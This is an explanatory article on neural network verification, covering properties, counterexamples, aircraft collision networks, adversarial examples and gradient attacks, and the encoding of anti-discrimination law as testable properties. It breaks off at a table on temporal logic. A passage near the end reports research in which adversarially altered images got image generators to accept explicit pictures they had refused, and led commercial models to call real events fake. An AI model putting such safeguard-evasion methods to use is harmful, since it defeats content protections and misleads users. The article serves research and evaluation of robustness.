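# Finding inputs that make a neural network break a safety or legal rule, with probabilistic guarantees

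## What it means for a neural network to break a rule

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, which a training procedure tunes until the function gives good answers on a collection of examples. Engineers use neural networks to recognise objects in images, score loan applications and advise pilots. The inputs a network may meet in use are practically unlimited, so good behaviour on the training examples or on further test data does not guarantee good behaviour on other inputs. Neural network verification is the branch of computer science that addresses this problem. Its practitioners write down a rule that the network must obey, such as "turn away from an aircraft dead ahead" or "the applicant's sex must not change the decision", and then either find an input on which the network breaks the rule or prove that no such input exists.

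Proving that a large network follows a rule on every input can be infeasible. A weaker alternative is a probabilistic guarantee that the network breaks the rule on at most a small, stated share of inputs. The randomised procedure that produces this guarantee has only a small, known chance of being wrong. Both kinds of result require an exact definition of breaking a rule, which is easiest to work out on a network small enough to analyse by hand.

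### A network as a function

The networks in this field consist of layers of units. Each unit takes a weighted sum of the values in the previous layer, adds a constant called the bias, and applies an activation function. The usual choice is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, max(0, x), which replaces negative numbers with 0 and leaves other numbers unchanged. If V is the list of values in one layer, W the table of weights and B the list of biases, the next layer has the values max(0, WV + B), computed entry by entry. The final layer often omits the max so that outputs can be negative. Training sets W and B, which then stay fixed, so the trained network always gives the same output for the same input.

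The running example has two inputs, two ReLUs and one output:

N(x1, x2) = 0.5 − max(0, x1 + x2 − 1) + max(0, x1 − x2)

Both inputs lie between 0 and 1, and the rule is that the output must be at least 0. Three evaluations show how the network behaves.

- At (0.2, 0.4) both sums inside the ReLUs are negative (−0.4 and −0.2), so both ReLUs give 0 and the output is 0.5.
- At (0.9, 0.7) the ReLUs give 0.6 and 0.2, and the output is 0.5 − 0.6 + 0.2 = 0.1. The rule holds, narrowly.
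- At (0.7, 0.9), the same two numbers swapped, the ReLUs give 0.6 and 0, and the output is −0.1. The rule fails.

### Properties and the inputs that violate them

Checking a rule mechanically requires stating it as a property, which has two parts. The precondition defines which inputs the rule applies to, and the postcondition defines what their outputs must satisfy. In the running example, the precondition is that x1 and x2 both lie between 0 and 1, and the postcondition is that N(x1, x2) ≥ 0. The property holds if every input that meets the precondition gives an output that meets the postcondition.

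A violating input meets the precondition but produces an output that breaks the postcondition. If the property encodes a legal rule, such an input is also called non-compliant. A single violating input given as proof that the property fails is a counterexample, such as (0.7, 0.9) in this example. Anyone can confirm a counterexample by running the network once, but proving that none exists requires an argument about infinitely many inputs. For this reason, when two verification programs disagree in the field's annual competition, the one that reports a violation has the burden of proof and must provide a working counterexample (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*).

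Many papers use the second part of the property to describe the bad outputs instead of the allowed ones. *The #DNN-Verification Problem* (Marzari, Corsi and colleagues, 2023) does this, and the competition's specification files likewise describe a counterexample. Under this convention, "satisfiable" means that the program has found an input that breaks the rule, and "unsatisfiable" means that no such input exists.

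The violation set of a network and property is the set of all violating inputs. In the running example, we can find it with a little algebra. Each ReLU is either active (its sum is positive) or inactive (its sum is zero or less), and once the states of both ReLUs are fixed, the network is a linear formula.

| x1 + x2 − 1 | x1 − x2 | Output | Rule fails when |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or less | 0 or less | 0.5 | never |
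| 0 or less | positive | 0.5 + x1 − x2 | never |
| positive | 0 or less | 1.5 − x1 − x2 | x1 + x2 > 1.5 |
| positive | positive | 1.5 − 2·x2 | x2 > 0.75 |

The last two rows together give a four-sided region in the upper right of the input square, with corners at (0.75, 0.75), (1, 0.75), (1, 1) and (0.5, 1). The region excludes its lower and slanting edges because the output there is exactly 0, which the rule allows.

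The violation rate is the share of the precondition's inputs that violate the property. In the running example, it is 3/32, or 9.375%, measured by area. A tester who drew ten inputs uniformly at random from the square would see no violation about 37% of the time. Inputs can be weighted by area (or volume, when there are more inputs) or by a stated probability distribution, and the two can give very different rates for the same violation set. Marzari and colleagues use a third measure, which is nearly equivalent to volume. They treat the inputs as a fine grid, because a computer stores only so many decimal digits, and divide the number of violating grid points by the total number of grid points.

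### Small changes to one input

Some rules have no natural precondition. In *Safety Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, Huang, Kwiatkowska and colleagues (2016) point out that an image classifier lacks a specification in the usual sense, because ideally it would agree with a human observer, whose judgment nobody can write down as a formula. They instead take one image and a user-chosen region around it in which every image should, to human eyes, belong to the same class, and require the network's classification to stay constant throughout that region.

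The size of such a region is the perturbation radius r, the largest change allowed to an input under a stated measure of distance. Under the maximum distance, r limits the change in each input variable separately, so in two dimensions the region is a square. Under the Euclidean distance, r limits the straight-line length of the change, so the region is a disc. A network is locally robust at an input for a radius r if no change within r alters its decision. This property also has a precondition, that the changed input is within r of the original, and a postcondition, that the network makes the same decision for both.

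Suppose the running example approves a request when its output is at least 0. At (0.6, 0.6) the output is 0.3, so the network approves. The nearest inputs where the decision changes lie just beyond the corner (0.75, 0.75). That corner is 0.15 away under the maximum distance, so the network is locally robust at (0.6, 0.6) for every radius up to 0.15. The same corner is about 0.212 away under the Euclidean distance. A robustness radius is therefore ambiguous unless the distance is stated, even with two inputs. The discrepancy can grow with the number of inputs, because under the maximum distance they can all change by the full radius at once.

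The radius also differs from one input to the next. In the running example, the input (0.9, 0.7) can change by only 0.05, in either distance, before x2 passes 0.75. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) tested five arbitrarily chosen inputs to a real network under the maximum distance. For three of them, it proved that no change up to 0.1 altered the decision. For the other two, the limit was between 0.025 and 0.05. The paper concluded that acceptable thresholds would have to be set separately for each input. By contrast, requiring robustness at all inputs at once involves comparing pairs of inputs, which needs two copies of the network.

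### The aircraft networks

The network in that experiment comes from ACAS Xu, the most heavily used test case in the field. ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft that uses sensor measurements to advise whether and how to turn. Its developers first stored the advice in a lookup table, but the table took more than 2 gigabytes, a worrying amount for certified avionics hardware. They then trained networks to reproduce it in under 3 megabytes, but this created a certification problem. Earlier practice had been to run the system through 1.5 million simulated encounters, and as Katz and colleagues note, no number of simulated encounters can rule out a fault somewhere in the continuous range of inputs between them.

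There are 45 networks, one for each combination of five previous advisories and nine values of the time until the two aircraft lose their vertical separation. Each has five inputs:

- the distance to the other aircraft, known as the intruder
- the direction in which the intruder lies
- the intruder's heading
- the speed of one's own aircraft
- the speed of the intruder

Each network then has six hidden layers of 50 ReLU units and five outputs, which are scores for "clear of conflict" (stay on course), weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right. The system chooses the option with the lowest score, rather than the highest as is usual. These networks are tiny, with about 13,000 parameters each; the 2026 competition also included an image classifier with 138 million.

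Katz and colleagues formulated ten properties for the system. Property 2 is the one that recurs in later experiments. Its precondition describes a slow intruder far away:

- distance of at least 55,947.691 feet (about 17 kilometres)
- own speed of at least 1,145 feet per second
- intruder speed of at most 60 feet per second

The postcondition is that "clear of conflict" must not have the highest of the five scores. The highest score marks the worst option, so when the other aircraft is distant and slow, the network can score another option as better than staying on course, but it must never score staying on course as the worst.

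Most of the networks violate it. Katz and colleagues checked the 36 networks whose previous advisory was something other than "clear of conflict" and reported counterexamples for 35. That count was slightly too high, because a rounding bug made Katz and colleagues' program return spurious counterexamples on two safe networks, as *Efficient Formal Safety Analysis of Neural Networks* (2018) reports in a footnote. Later work, including Marzari and colleagues and *A Robust Optimisation Perspective on Counterexample-Guided Repair of Neural Networks* (2023), counts 34 violating networks out of all 45. The two counts cover different sets of networks, so they need not differ by exactly two.

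The violations of property 2 turned out to be tolerable. Katz and colleagues explain that the networks have a strong bias towards repeating their previous advisory, so a network whose last output was a turn may keep favouring a turn even when the intruder is far away. The violation of property 8, by contrast, called for retraining the network. That property covers a large vertical separation after a "weak left" advisory, and requires the network either to repeat that advisory or to output "clear of conflict". The counterexample confirmed a discrepancy between the network and the lookup table that had already appeared in simulations. A counterexample establishes that the network and the property disagree, but deciding which of them to correct requires knowledge of aircraft.

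The original ten properties now pose little challenge to verification programs, though the networks remain useful for harder questions than whether a property holds. In 2017, a single check took anywhere from seconds to days, and some never finished. The 2026 competition posed 186 of these problems, with properties 1 to 4 on all 45 networks and the other six on one network each, and allowed 116 seconds for each problem. Ladner and colleagues report that three programs settled every one, with the property holding in 139 cases and failing in 47.

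### Four different questions

Given a network and a property, one can ask:

1. Is there a violating input?
2. How many are there, or what share of the inputs do they make up?
3. Where in the input space do they lie?
4. How likely is one to occur in use?

For the running example, the answers are yes, 9.375% by area, the four-sided region described above, and "it depends". The first three were easy to find because the network has only two inputs, and its two ReLUs allow only four combinations of active and inactive units. A network with 300 ReLUs allows up to 2^300 combinations. In general, deciding whether a rule-breaking input exists is NP-complete, and exact counting is expected to be harder.

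Knowing whether any input violates a property may reveal little about what share of inputs do, and vice versa. Marzari and colleagues estimated, with at least 99% confidence, that the ACAS Xu network for a previous advisory of "weak left" and 60 seconds to loss of vertical separation violates property 2 on between 2.35% and 5.22% of the inputs that the precondition covers. A program that looks only for a counterexample would have returned one such input and stopped. For the network with a previous advisory of "weak right" and 5 seconds to go, their estimate ran from 0 to 2.54%, which leaves open whether any violating input exists. An exhaustive check showed in 74 seconds that none does.

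How likely a network is to break a rule in use depends on how often each input occurs, which neither the network nor the property specifies. Despite its 9.375% violation rate, the running example would never break its rule if it only received inputs with x1 at or below 0.5, and it would break the rule nearly every time if its inputs clustered around (0.9, 0.95). Statisticians have long judged classifiers by their risk, which is the probability of a wrong answer weighted by how often each input occurs. Huang and colleagues deliberately set that measure aside because they were concerned with whether an individual decision is safe. For property 2, a violation rate of a few per cent by volume is not an estimate of how often an aircraft would meet the problem, which depends on how often it flies at more than 1,145 feet per second with a nearly stationary intruder 17 kilometres away.

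## How a small change to an input changes the output

In the running example, the input (0.70, 0.79) satisfies the rule with an output of 0.01, while (0.71, 0.80) breaks it with an output of −0.01. This is unsurprising because the first point is already at the edge of the violation set. More surprisingly, nearly every image that a large image classifier classifies correctly has a violating input so close by that people cannot see the difference. Such an input is a counterexample to local robustness, and researchers call it an adversarial example. They call any procedure that looks for one an attack, even when engineers use it to test their own network.

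### Many small changes add up

The effect is easiest to see in a linear model, which multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. Suppose the weights are w1 to wn and no input may change by more than r. To push the output up as far as possible, raise every input with a positive weight by r and lower every input with a negative weight by r. Each input then contributes r times the size of its weight, so the output rises by

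r · (|w1| + |w2| + … + |wn|)

No other change within r has a larger effect.

A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels consists of 150,528 numbers, three for each pixel. Suppose each number ranges from 0 to 1 and every weight is 0.01 or −0.01. Changing one number across its whole range then moves the output by 0.01. Ordinary image files store 256 levels of brightness, so the smallest possible change is 1/255, which nobody would notice. But if all 150,528 numbers change by 1/255, each in the direction that lowers the output, the output falls by 150,528 × 0.01 / 255, or about 5.9. If the output is the log-odds of a label, this turns a probability of 95% into one of 5%. If the directions were chosen at random, the contributions would nearly cancel.

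*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) sets out this arithmetic and tests it on a linear classifier that tells handwritten 3s from 7s. A worst-case change of 0.25 per pixel raised the classifier's error rate from 1.6% to 99%. People could still read the changed digits because the images are almost purely black and white.

### Following the gradient

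The gradient of a ReLU network at an input consists of the weights of the linear formula that applies there. At (0.70, 0.79) the running example has the formula 1.5 − x1 − x2, so the gradient is (−1, −1). Raising both inputs by 0.01 lowers the output by 0.02, from 0.01 to −0.01. For larger networks, software computes the gradient by backpropagation, which training also uses and which takes about as much computation as a few runs of the network.

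To turn this into a general search, let m(x) be a margin, a number that is negative when the rule fails at x and positive when it holds with room to spare. In the running example, m is simply the output. Goodfellow and colleagues' attack, the fast gradient sign method, takes one step:

1. Compute the gradient of m at the original input x.
2. Move every input by r in the direction that lowers m: x′ = x − r · sign(gradient).
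3. Run the network on x′. If m(x′) is negative, x′ is a counterexample.

For a linear model this is exactly the worst case. In a deep network the formula may change on the way to x′, and a single long step can then miss. The standard remedy is projected gradient descent, which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, studied in detail:

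1. Pick a random starting point within r of x.
2. Compute the gradient at the current point and move every input by a small step a in the direction that lowers m.
3. Project the result back into the allowed region. Under the maximum distance, this means clipping every input that has strayed more than r from its original value.
4. Stop if m is negative. Otherwise return to step 2, up to a fixed number of times.
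5. If no counterexample has turned up, start again from another random point.

The restarts matter even when the network has only two inputs. If the allowed region is the whole square of the running example, small enough steps lead into the violation set from any starting point with x1 + x2 above 1. From almost any other point, they end on a plateau where both ReLUs are inactive, the output is 0.5 and the gradient is zero. Each start therefore succeeds with probability one half. The chance that ten starts all fail is about 0.1%, compared with 37% for ten random test inputs, which need fewer runs of the network.

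### Rules other than "keep the label"

Both papers describe the search as raising the loss, the measure of error that training lowers. Any margin will do instead, so the same search can test rules that have nothing to do with labels:

- If an output must be at least c, the margin is that output minus c.
- If several conditions must all hold, take the smallest of their margins.
- If one of several conditions is enough, take the largest.

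For the rule "keep the label", the margin is the score of the correct label minus the highest other score. Property 2 of the aircraft networks forbids "clear of conflict" from having the highest score, so its margin is the highest of the other four scores minus the score of "clear of conflict". Property 8 allows two advisories, and the network's output is the advisory with the lowest score. For each allowed advisory, the difference is the lowest of the other four scores minus that advisory's score, and the margin is the larger of the two differences. The projection step enforces the precondition, and for a box it again clips each input to its allowed range.

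The margin has to change gradually because the search follows its gradient. A function that returns 1 when the rule holds and −1 when it fails has the right sign everywhere, but its gradient is zero almost everywhere.

### The first experiments, 2013 to 2017

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, used a general-purpose optimiser to look for the smallest change that would give an image a chosen wrong label. They succeeded for every network and every image they tried. In one demonstration, AlexNet, then a leading image classifier, labelled a series of altered photographs "ostrich". The average distortion over 64 images was 0.0065 on a scale from 0 to 1, less than two brightness levels.

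The changes also caused errors in other networks. Szegedy and colleagues built adversarial digits for one network and tested them on others with a different design, whose error rates ranged from 2% to 87%. Some of the changes also worked on networks trained on entirely separate examples. This transfer made the problem unlikely to be a quirk of one training run, and it later allowed attacks on systems whose weights are secret.

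Goodfellow and colleagues reduced the computation needed for the search to a single step. This step raised the error rate of a deep digit classifier to 89.4%, and the network was on average 97.6% confident in its wrong answers. Szegedy and colleagues had described adversarial examples as small, improbable "pockets", but Goodfellow and colleagues found wrong answers over long unbroken stretches when they moved in the attack direction. *Universal adversarial perturbations* (2016) then showed that a single fixed pattern can make a network misclassify most photographs it is added to.

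Mądry and colleagues used the attack to train networks, a method now called adversarial training. At each step, they replaced the training images with the worst versions that projected gradient descent could find within r, then adjusted the weights to lower the loss on those versions. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, the resulting network classified 87.3% of unaltered images correctly. With r set to 8 brightness levels, it classified 56.1% correctly under the one-step attack and 45.8% under 20 steps of projected gradient descent. Testing with only the one-step attack would therefore have overstated its robustness by about ten percentage points.

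### Why such inputs exist

Researchers have not settled on one explanation for why small input changes can alter the output so much. Before 2014, many suspected that deep networks were too irregular. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they are too linear. Engineers favour units such as ReLUs because nearly linear functions are easy to train, but in such functions many small changes, each chosen to push the output the same way, can add up to a large one. The success of a one-step attack supports this argument, since the attack would fail if slopes changed quickly. The argument also fits the finding that an input made to fool one network can fool another, because networks that learn the same task from similar data should end up with similar weights. When a deep network and a linear classifier both misread an adversarial digit, they agreed on the wrong answer 84.6% of the time. A radial basis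 function network, which responds to how close an input is to a stored point and is much less linear, agreed with the deep network in 54.3% of such cases.

*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the linearity assumption directly. Real images and their one-step adversarial versions lay in different linear regions, so a single linear formula does not cover both. The network also changed formula more often in the attack direction than in a random one. The slope could still stay roughly the same across these changes, which is all the one-step attack needs. Mądry and colleagues' results are harder to reconcile with linearity, because some adversarial changes pointed against the gradient at the original image, where a linear model would predict a lower loss.

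The number of inputs also matters. Goodfellow and colleagues point out that people have poor intuitions about hundreds of dimensions, where effects too small to notice can add up to a large one. This helps explain why the changes can be invisible. But the figure of 5.9 assumes that the weights stay at 0.01. If they shrink in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of inputs, as starting weights usually do, the shift for the same image is about 1.5. Violating inputs also exist in networks with few inputs. The aircraft networks have five, and Katz and colleagues still found decisions that flipped within a change of 0.05.

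In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue that networks are sensitive to small changes because images contain "non-robust features". These are patterns that predict the class well but that people do not perceive and a tiny change can reverse. In their main experiment, they altered images slightly so that a network misclassified them, then relabelled each image with the wrong class the network had assigned. The resulting training set looks mislabelled to a person, but a new network trained on it performed well on ordinary images, so the tiny alterations must have carried real information about the classes.

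Later papers question parts of this account. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) identifies adversarial examples that don't use non-robust features and seem to be blind spots specific to one set of weights. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) objects that if non-robust features were as useful as natural ones, networks should be able to learn good general representations from them alone. *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations* (2023) challenges the idea that people cannot perceive non-robust features. Averaging the changes that several networks produce for one image reveals recognisable shapes, such as a frog.

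These accounts are compatible, since a nearly linear network that adds up many faint but predictive patterns would fit all of them, but they suggest different fixes. Retraining may remove a blind spot in one set of weights, but if fragile patterns predict the class, a network trained only for accuracy will keep learning them.

### When a search finds nothing

When an attack fails, either no violating input exists within distance r or the search missed it. In the running example, a gradient search starting at (0.2, 0.4) never moves because the gradient there is zero. It would find no violation for r = 0.5, although the counterexample (0.7, 0.9) is exactly 0.5 away.

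Defences can produce the same effect on a large scale. Some pass the image through a step that has no usable gradient, and others add randomness so that the gradient changes direction each time it is computed. Researchers call this gradient masking. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, 2018) examined nine defences from one leading conference and found that seven relied on it. They broke six of these completely and one partially. They substituted the gradient of a similar, smoother function where a step had no gradient, and averaged the gradient over many runs where the defence was random. Adversarial training was one of the two defences that did not depend on masking, and its claimed robustness held up.

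Athalye and colleagues also list signs that a search is missing violations that exist. For example, a one-step attack may beat a repeated one, random sampling may find violations that the gradient search misses, or a larger r may bring no more successes. An attack with no limit on r should succeed every time, since it could replace the whole image, so any failure there is also a sign.

By 2020, researchers who proposed new defences routinely tested them with adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the defence. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) still broke thirteen defences that had been tested this way.

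A later defence, Ensemble Everything Everywhere, failed in stages as attacks on it grew stronger. It combines a network's predictions on several noisy copies of an image at different resolutions. It did well against AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks that needs no tuning. Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, then strengthened the search step by step. They measured robust accuracy, the share of test images that the network still classifies correctly under attack, here with r = 8/255. CIFAR-100 is a version of CIFAR-10 with a hundred classes.

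| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| Projected gradient descent, 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| Same, aimed at a copy that averages the judgments | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| Same, with gradients averaged over the noise | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| Same, with further tuning | 11.3% | 13.8% |

The largest drop in accuracy on CIFAR-10 came from attacking a simplified copy of the defence and using the resulting images against the original. The original's rule for combining judgments had hidden the gradients useful for the attack.

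An earlier version of the attackers' own evaluation had a bug that let the changes grow to ten times the permitted size. Stanislav Fort, one of the defence's creators, found it. The corrected attack saves its images to disk, and a separate program checks them against the original. If an attack fails, there is no violating image to check, and ruling out violating inputs requires a proof or an exhaustive search. Huang and colleagues do such a search by covering a region with a finite set of points.

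### Attacks and defences in 2025 and 2026

Any robust accuracy that comes from attacks is therefore an upper limit, which a better attack may lower. RobustBench, the main public leaderboard, uses AutoAttack so that defences face the same test, and also accepts adaptive attacks that lower a score. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, compared its 186 networks with ordinary ones. The most robust networks, as of July 2026, scored as follows (ImageNet is a large collection of photographs in a thousand classes):

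| Test images | r | Unaltered images | Under AutoAttack | Best ordinary network, unaltered images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 93.6% | 75.28% | 99.50% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 75.13% | 44.78% | 96.08% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 78.80% | 62.12% | 91.00% |

Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 has risen by almost thirty points since 2017, but even there the best network still misclassifies a quarter of the images under an attack within 8 brightness levels. All three top entries use the same method from 2024, and the leaderboard has no newer entry. Robust networks are also less accurate on unaltered images, by an average of 7.6 points on CIFAR-10 and 17.5 on CIFAR-100 compared with ordinary networks of the same or a similar design.

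More training data and larger networks make a network more robust, up to a point. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) cites earlier work in which robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 levelled off near 90%, partly because some of the attacked images also fooled people. The rule that the label must not change is wrong for those images.

New defences still prove much less robust than they first appear once the attacker knows about them. *Backdoor as Probe* (2026) protects CLIP, a widely used model that matches images with text, by adding a detector for altered images. Its robust accuracy on ImageNet fell from 39.6% to 27.2% when the attacker also tried to evade the detector, compared with 0.3% for CLIP without the defence. The figure rose to 34.7% when the attacker put too much weight on evading the detector, so a badly tuned attack would have overstated the defence's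 robustness. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) tested protections for AI agents that read web pages. Compressing the page image gave 40.0% robust accuracy against an attacker unaware of the compression and 8.3% against one who knew.

*DIGN* (2026), a defence that uses random noise, kept about 75.8% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under two attacks adapted to it, roughly level with the leaderboard's best. Tramèr and colleagues broke defences that had also withstood adaptive attacks, so this figure too is best read as an upper limit.

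Attackers have moved on to commercial models that answer questions about images. Most of these models have secret weights, so an attacker cannot compute their gradients, but can instead try transferring adversarial images made on public models. In *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) ran ordinary projected gradient descent on public CLIP models, usually with r = 8/255. They maximised the similarity between the models' internal representations of the altered image and a chosen target, rather than a label's margin.

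Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues altered eight photographs of well-documented historical events towards the text "fake news" and asked six models whether the events were real. Claude Opus 4.6 called them fake in 37.5% of trials, GPT 5.4 in 67.5% and Gemini 3 Pro in 100%. Three image generators that had refused to redraw ten explicit pictures accepted between 70% and 100% of versions altered to resemble dolls or teddy bears. Making a model mistake one celebrity for another specific one was harder, with success rates between 22% and 54%. Images with prominent text were also harder to attack, probably because the models read the words. A medicine box required raising r to 32/255.

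They deliberately used old techniques, so their success rates understate what a determined attacker could do. *One Attack to Fool Them All* (2026) attributes earlier attacks' failure to transfer well to other models to their using only the public model's final layer, which ties the altered image too closely to that model. In *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026), models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all described an altered picture of a panda as a dog.

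## Turning a legal rule into a testable property

An attack can search for breaches of any rule that has a numerical margin. The aircraft properties were easy to put in this form because engineers wrote them in feet and seconds. Statutes are written in words, so someone must first decide which inputs a law covers, which outputs it forbids and exactly where the threshold for a violation lies. Some laws keep their meaning much better than others when translated this way.

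### Unequal treatment

Title VII of the US Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employers to discriminate against anyone "because of" race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), a Justice Department opinion, cites a Supreme Court reading of such wording as a test of cause. The test is whether the decision would have been different if only the protected attribute had been different. Anyone with access to a neural network can check this by changing the applicant's sex in the input and rerunning the network, which is impossible with a human manager's decision.

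Write an applicant as (s, z), where s is the protected attribute and z is everything else in the application. The rule then reads:

for all s, s′ and z: decision(s, z) = decision(s′, z)

This is the simplest form of individual fairness. It is a relational property, meaning it compares the network's outputs on two or more inputs, so a counterexample is a pair of applicants.

Suppose the network in the running example decides on loan requests. Let x1 be the amount requested, as a share of the maximum, and let x2 be the protected attribute, coded 0 for one group and 1 for the other. With x2 = 0 the output is 0.5 + x1, so the network approves every request. With x2 = 1 the output is 0.5 − x1, so it approves only requests for up to half the maximum. The inputs (0.7, 0) and (0.7, 1) give 1.2 and −0.2, so together they form a counterexample.

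Few real applicants are alike in everything but sex. Athavale, Bartocci and colleagues (2024), in *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence*, give a wider definition that also compares applicants who are merely similar:

for all (s, z) and (s′, z′): if s ≠ s′ and ‖z − z′‖ ≤ r, then decision(s, z) = decision(s′, z′)

Here ‖z − z′‖ is the distance between the two applications and r is the perturbation radius. For any r above 0, this version wrongly fails some networks that ignore the protected attribute x2. For example, a network that approves every request up to 0.5, regardless of x2, approves (0.49, 0) and rejects (0.51, 1), so it fails at r = 0.02. The same happens around the cut-off of any network that approves some amounts and rejects others.

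Athavale and colleagues therefore count a pair only if the network is confident about at least one of its members. They measure confidence with softmax, which turns the final scores into positive numbers that add up to 1, and require the largest number to exceed a threshold κ. Their program can also search for the lowest κ at which a given network satisfies the rule. The threshold removes false alarms near the cut-off, but it also exempts pairs of borderline applicants, whose outcomes a small bias changes most easily and for whom Title VII makes no exception. The simple form of the rule needs no threshold, because a network that ignores the attribute always passes it.

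### Unequal effect

In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), the Supreme Court applied Title VII to hiring requirements that did not mention race. The company required a high-school education or a passing score on a general intelligence test. According to the Office of Legal Counsel, neither requirement was significantly related to doing the job, and both disadvantaged black applicants and employees. The lower courts had found no intentional discrimination, but the Supreme Court ruled against the company. Lawyers call this kind of liability disparate impact.

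Its mathematical counterpart is group fairness, which compares rates of approval between groups. Sun, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks Against Group Fairness*, limit the difference between the rates to a tolerance t:

|P(approve | group A) − P(approve | group B)| ≤ t

One example is a network that predicts from census data whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. Its rates of "yes" predictions for men and women must differ by no more than 0.1.

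The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the US agency that enforces Title VII, uses a ratio instead. Under its Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which date from 1978, the EEOC (2024) generally treats a group's selection rate as evidence of "adverse impact" if it is below four-fifths of the highest group's rate. The property is:

P(select | group A) / P(select | group B) ≥ 0.8, where B is the group with the highest rate

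If an employer selects 30% of the women who apply and 40% of the men, the ratio is 0.75, below the required 0.8, so the property fails. Multiplying both sides of the inequality by the men's rate gives a margin that a search can try to lower, in this case 0.30 − 0.8 × 0.40 = −0.02. The same employer passes Sun and colleagues' version, because the difference between the rates is exactly 0.1, the most it allows. With rates of 70% for women and 85% for men, the employer would pass the ratio version, at about 0.82, but fail the difference version, at 0.15.

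The guidelines treat four-fifths as a rule of thumb. A smaller gap can still count as adverse impact if it is both statistically and practically significant, or if the employer discouraged a group from applying. A larger gap may not count if it is based on small numbers. If 20 women and 20 men apply and are hired at rates of 30% and 40%, six women and eight men are hired, and hiring one more woman would raise the ratio to 0.875, above four-fifths. With 2,000 applicants in each group, chance would be a very unlikely explanation for the same gap. The EEOC's *Title VII and AI* (2023) discussed how to assess adverse impact in hiring software that uses AI.

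Whether a network violates a group property depends on the whole population of applicants, so no single input or pair of inputs can show a violation. If both groups in the loan example request amounts spread evenly between 0 and the maximum, the network approves 100% of one group and 50% of the other, a ratio of 0.5. If everyone in the second group asks for less than half the maximum, the ratio is 1, although the network still treats the two groups differently. Sun and colleagues draw inputs uniformly unless the user supplies the real distribution, so their default result describes a hypothetical population.

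Correcting unequal selection rates can create unequal treatment of individuals. An employer could raise the women's selection rate from 30% to 32%, which just satisfies the four-fifths guideline, by lowering the pass mark for women only. A man and a woman with identical scores between the two marks would then get different decisions. The Supreme Court considered a similar conflict in *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009). The city of New Haven had discarded the results of a promotion exam for firefighters because white candidates did better. The Court held that this was unlawful unequal treatment, since the city had no strong evidence that keeping the results would have made it liable.

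### The effects rule in US law since 2025

Even before the recent changes, a low ratio did not settle a case. The Office of Legal Counsel sets out the procedure that Congress wrote into Title VII in 1991:

1. The claimant shows that a particular employment practice causes the disparity.
2. The employer may answer that the practice is related to the job and consistent with business necessity.
3. The claimant can still win by showing that the employer refuses an equally effective alternative with less disparity.

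The four-fifths calculation bears only on the first step, and it does not identify the cause.

In April 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which told federal agencies to give disparate impact low priority (Juffras 2025, *Anti-discrimination Law under the Second Trump Administration Part 2*). *More States Uphold Disparate Impact Theory Despite Federal Opposition*, by Allen and Timko, reports that the EEOC then closed investigations that rested on disparate impact alone. On 9 June 2026 the Office of Legal Counsel declared the EEOC's guidelines unconstitutional, arguing that liability for unequal results pushes employers to make decisions by race. The Office held that a practice needs only a rational connection to a valid business purpose, and that a disparity matters as a sign of intentional discrimination.

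This opinion does not bind courts or change the statute. The National Law Review's *Federal Enforcement of Disparate Impact Is Receding* (2026) notes that private claimants can still sue for disparate impact under Title VII, and that agencies now treat the same statistics as possible evidence of intent. The National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026) reports that the EEOC plans to issue a final rule withdrawing its disparate impact guidelines in November 2026, to take effect in January 2027. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the withdrawal went to the White House for review. The federal government's personnel office, OPM (2026), has already removed references to the guidelines from its own regulations. Allen and Timko count four states (California, New York, New Jersey and Illinois) that have put disparate impact into state law, some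 of which have also adopted the EEOC's guidelines.

Loans come under a different statute, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. In April 2026 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau decided to stop using disparate impact under that Act (Bloomberg Government, *US Fair Lending Enforcement Curbed Under Trump CFPB's Final Rule*, 2026), and the change took effect on 21 July. Greenberg Traurig considers it unclear whether courts will agree (*CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards*, 2026). The legal weight of a group fairness test on a loan network therefore depends on the court, the state and the year, and is less certain than that of a test of the individual property.

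### Traffic rules

Traffic law adds time. A driver who is too close to the car ahead because it has just cut in has done nothing wrong yet, but one who stays that close for a minute has. Temporal logic is a notation for conditions of this sort. It adds a few operators to ordinary logic:

| Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|
| G p | p holds at every moment from now on |
| F p | p holds at some moment from now on |
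| p U q | p holds until q becomes true |
| O[0,c] p | p held at some moment in the last c seconds |

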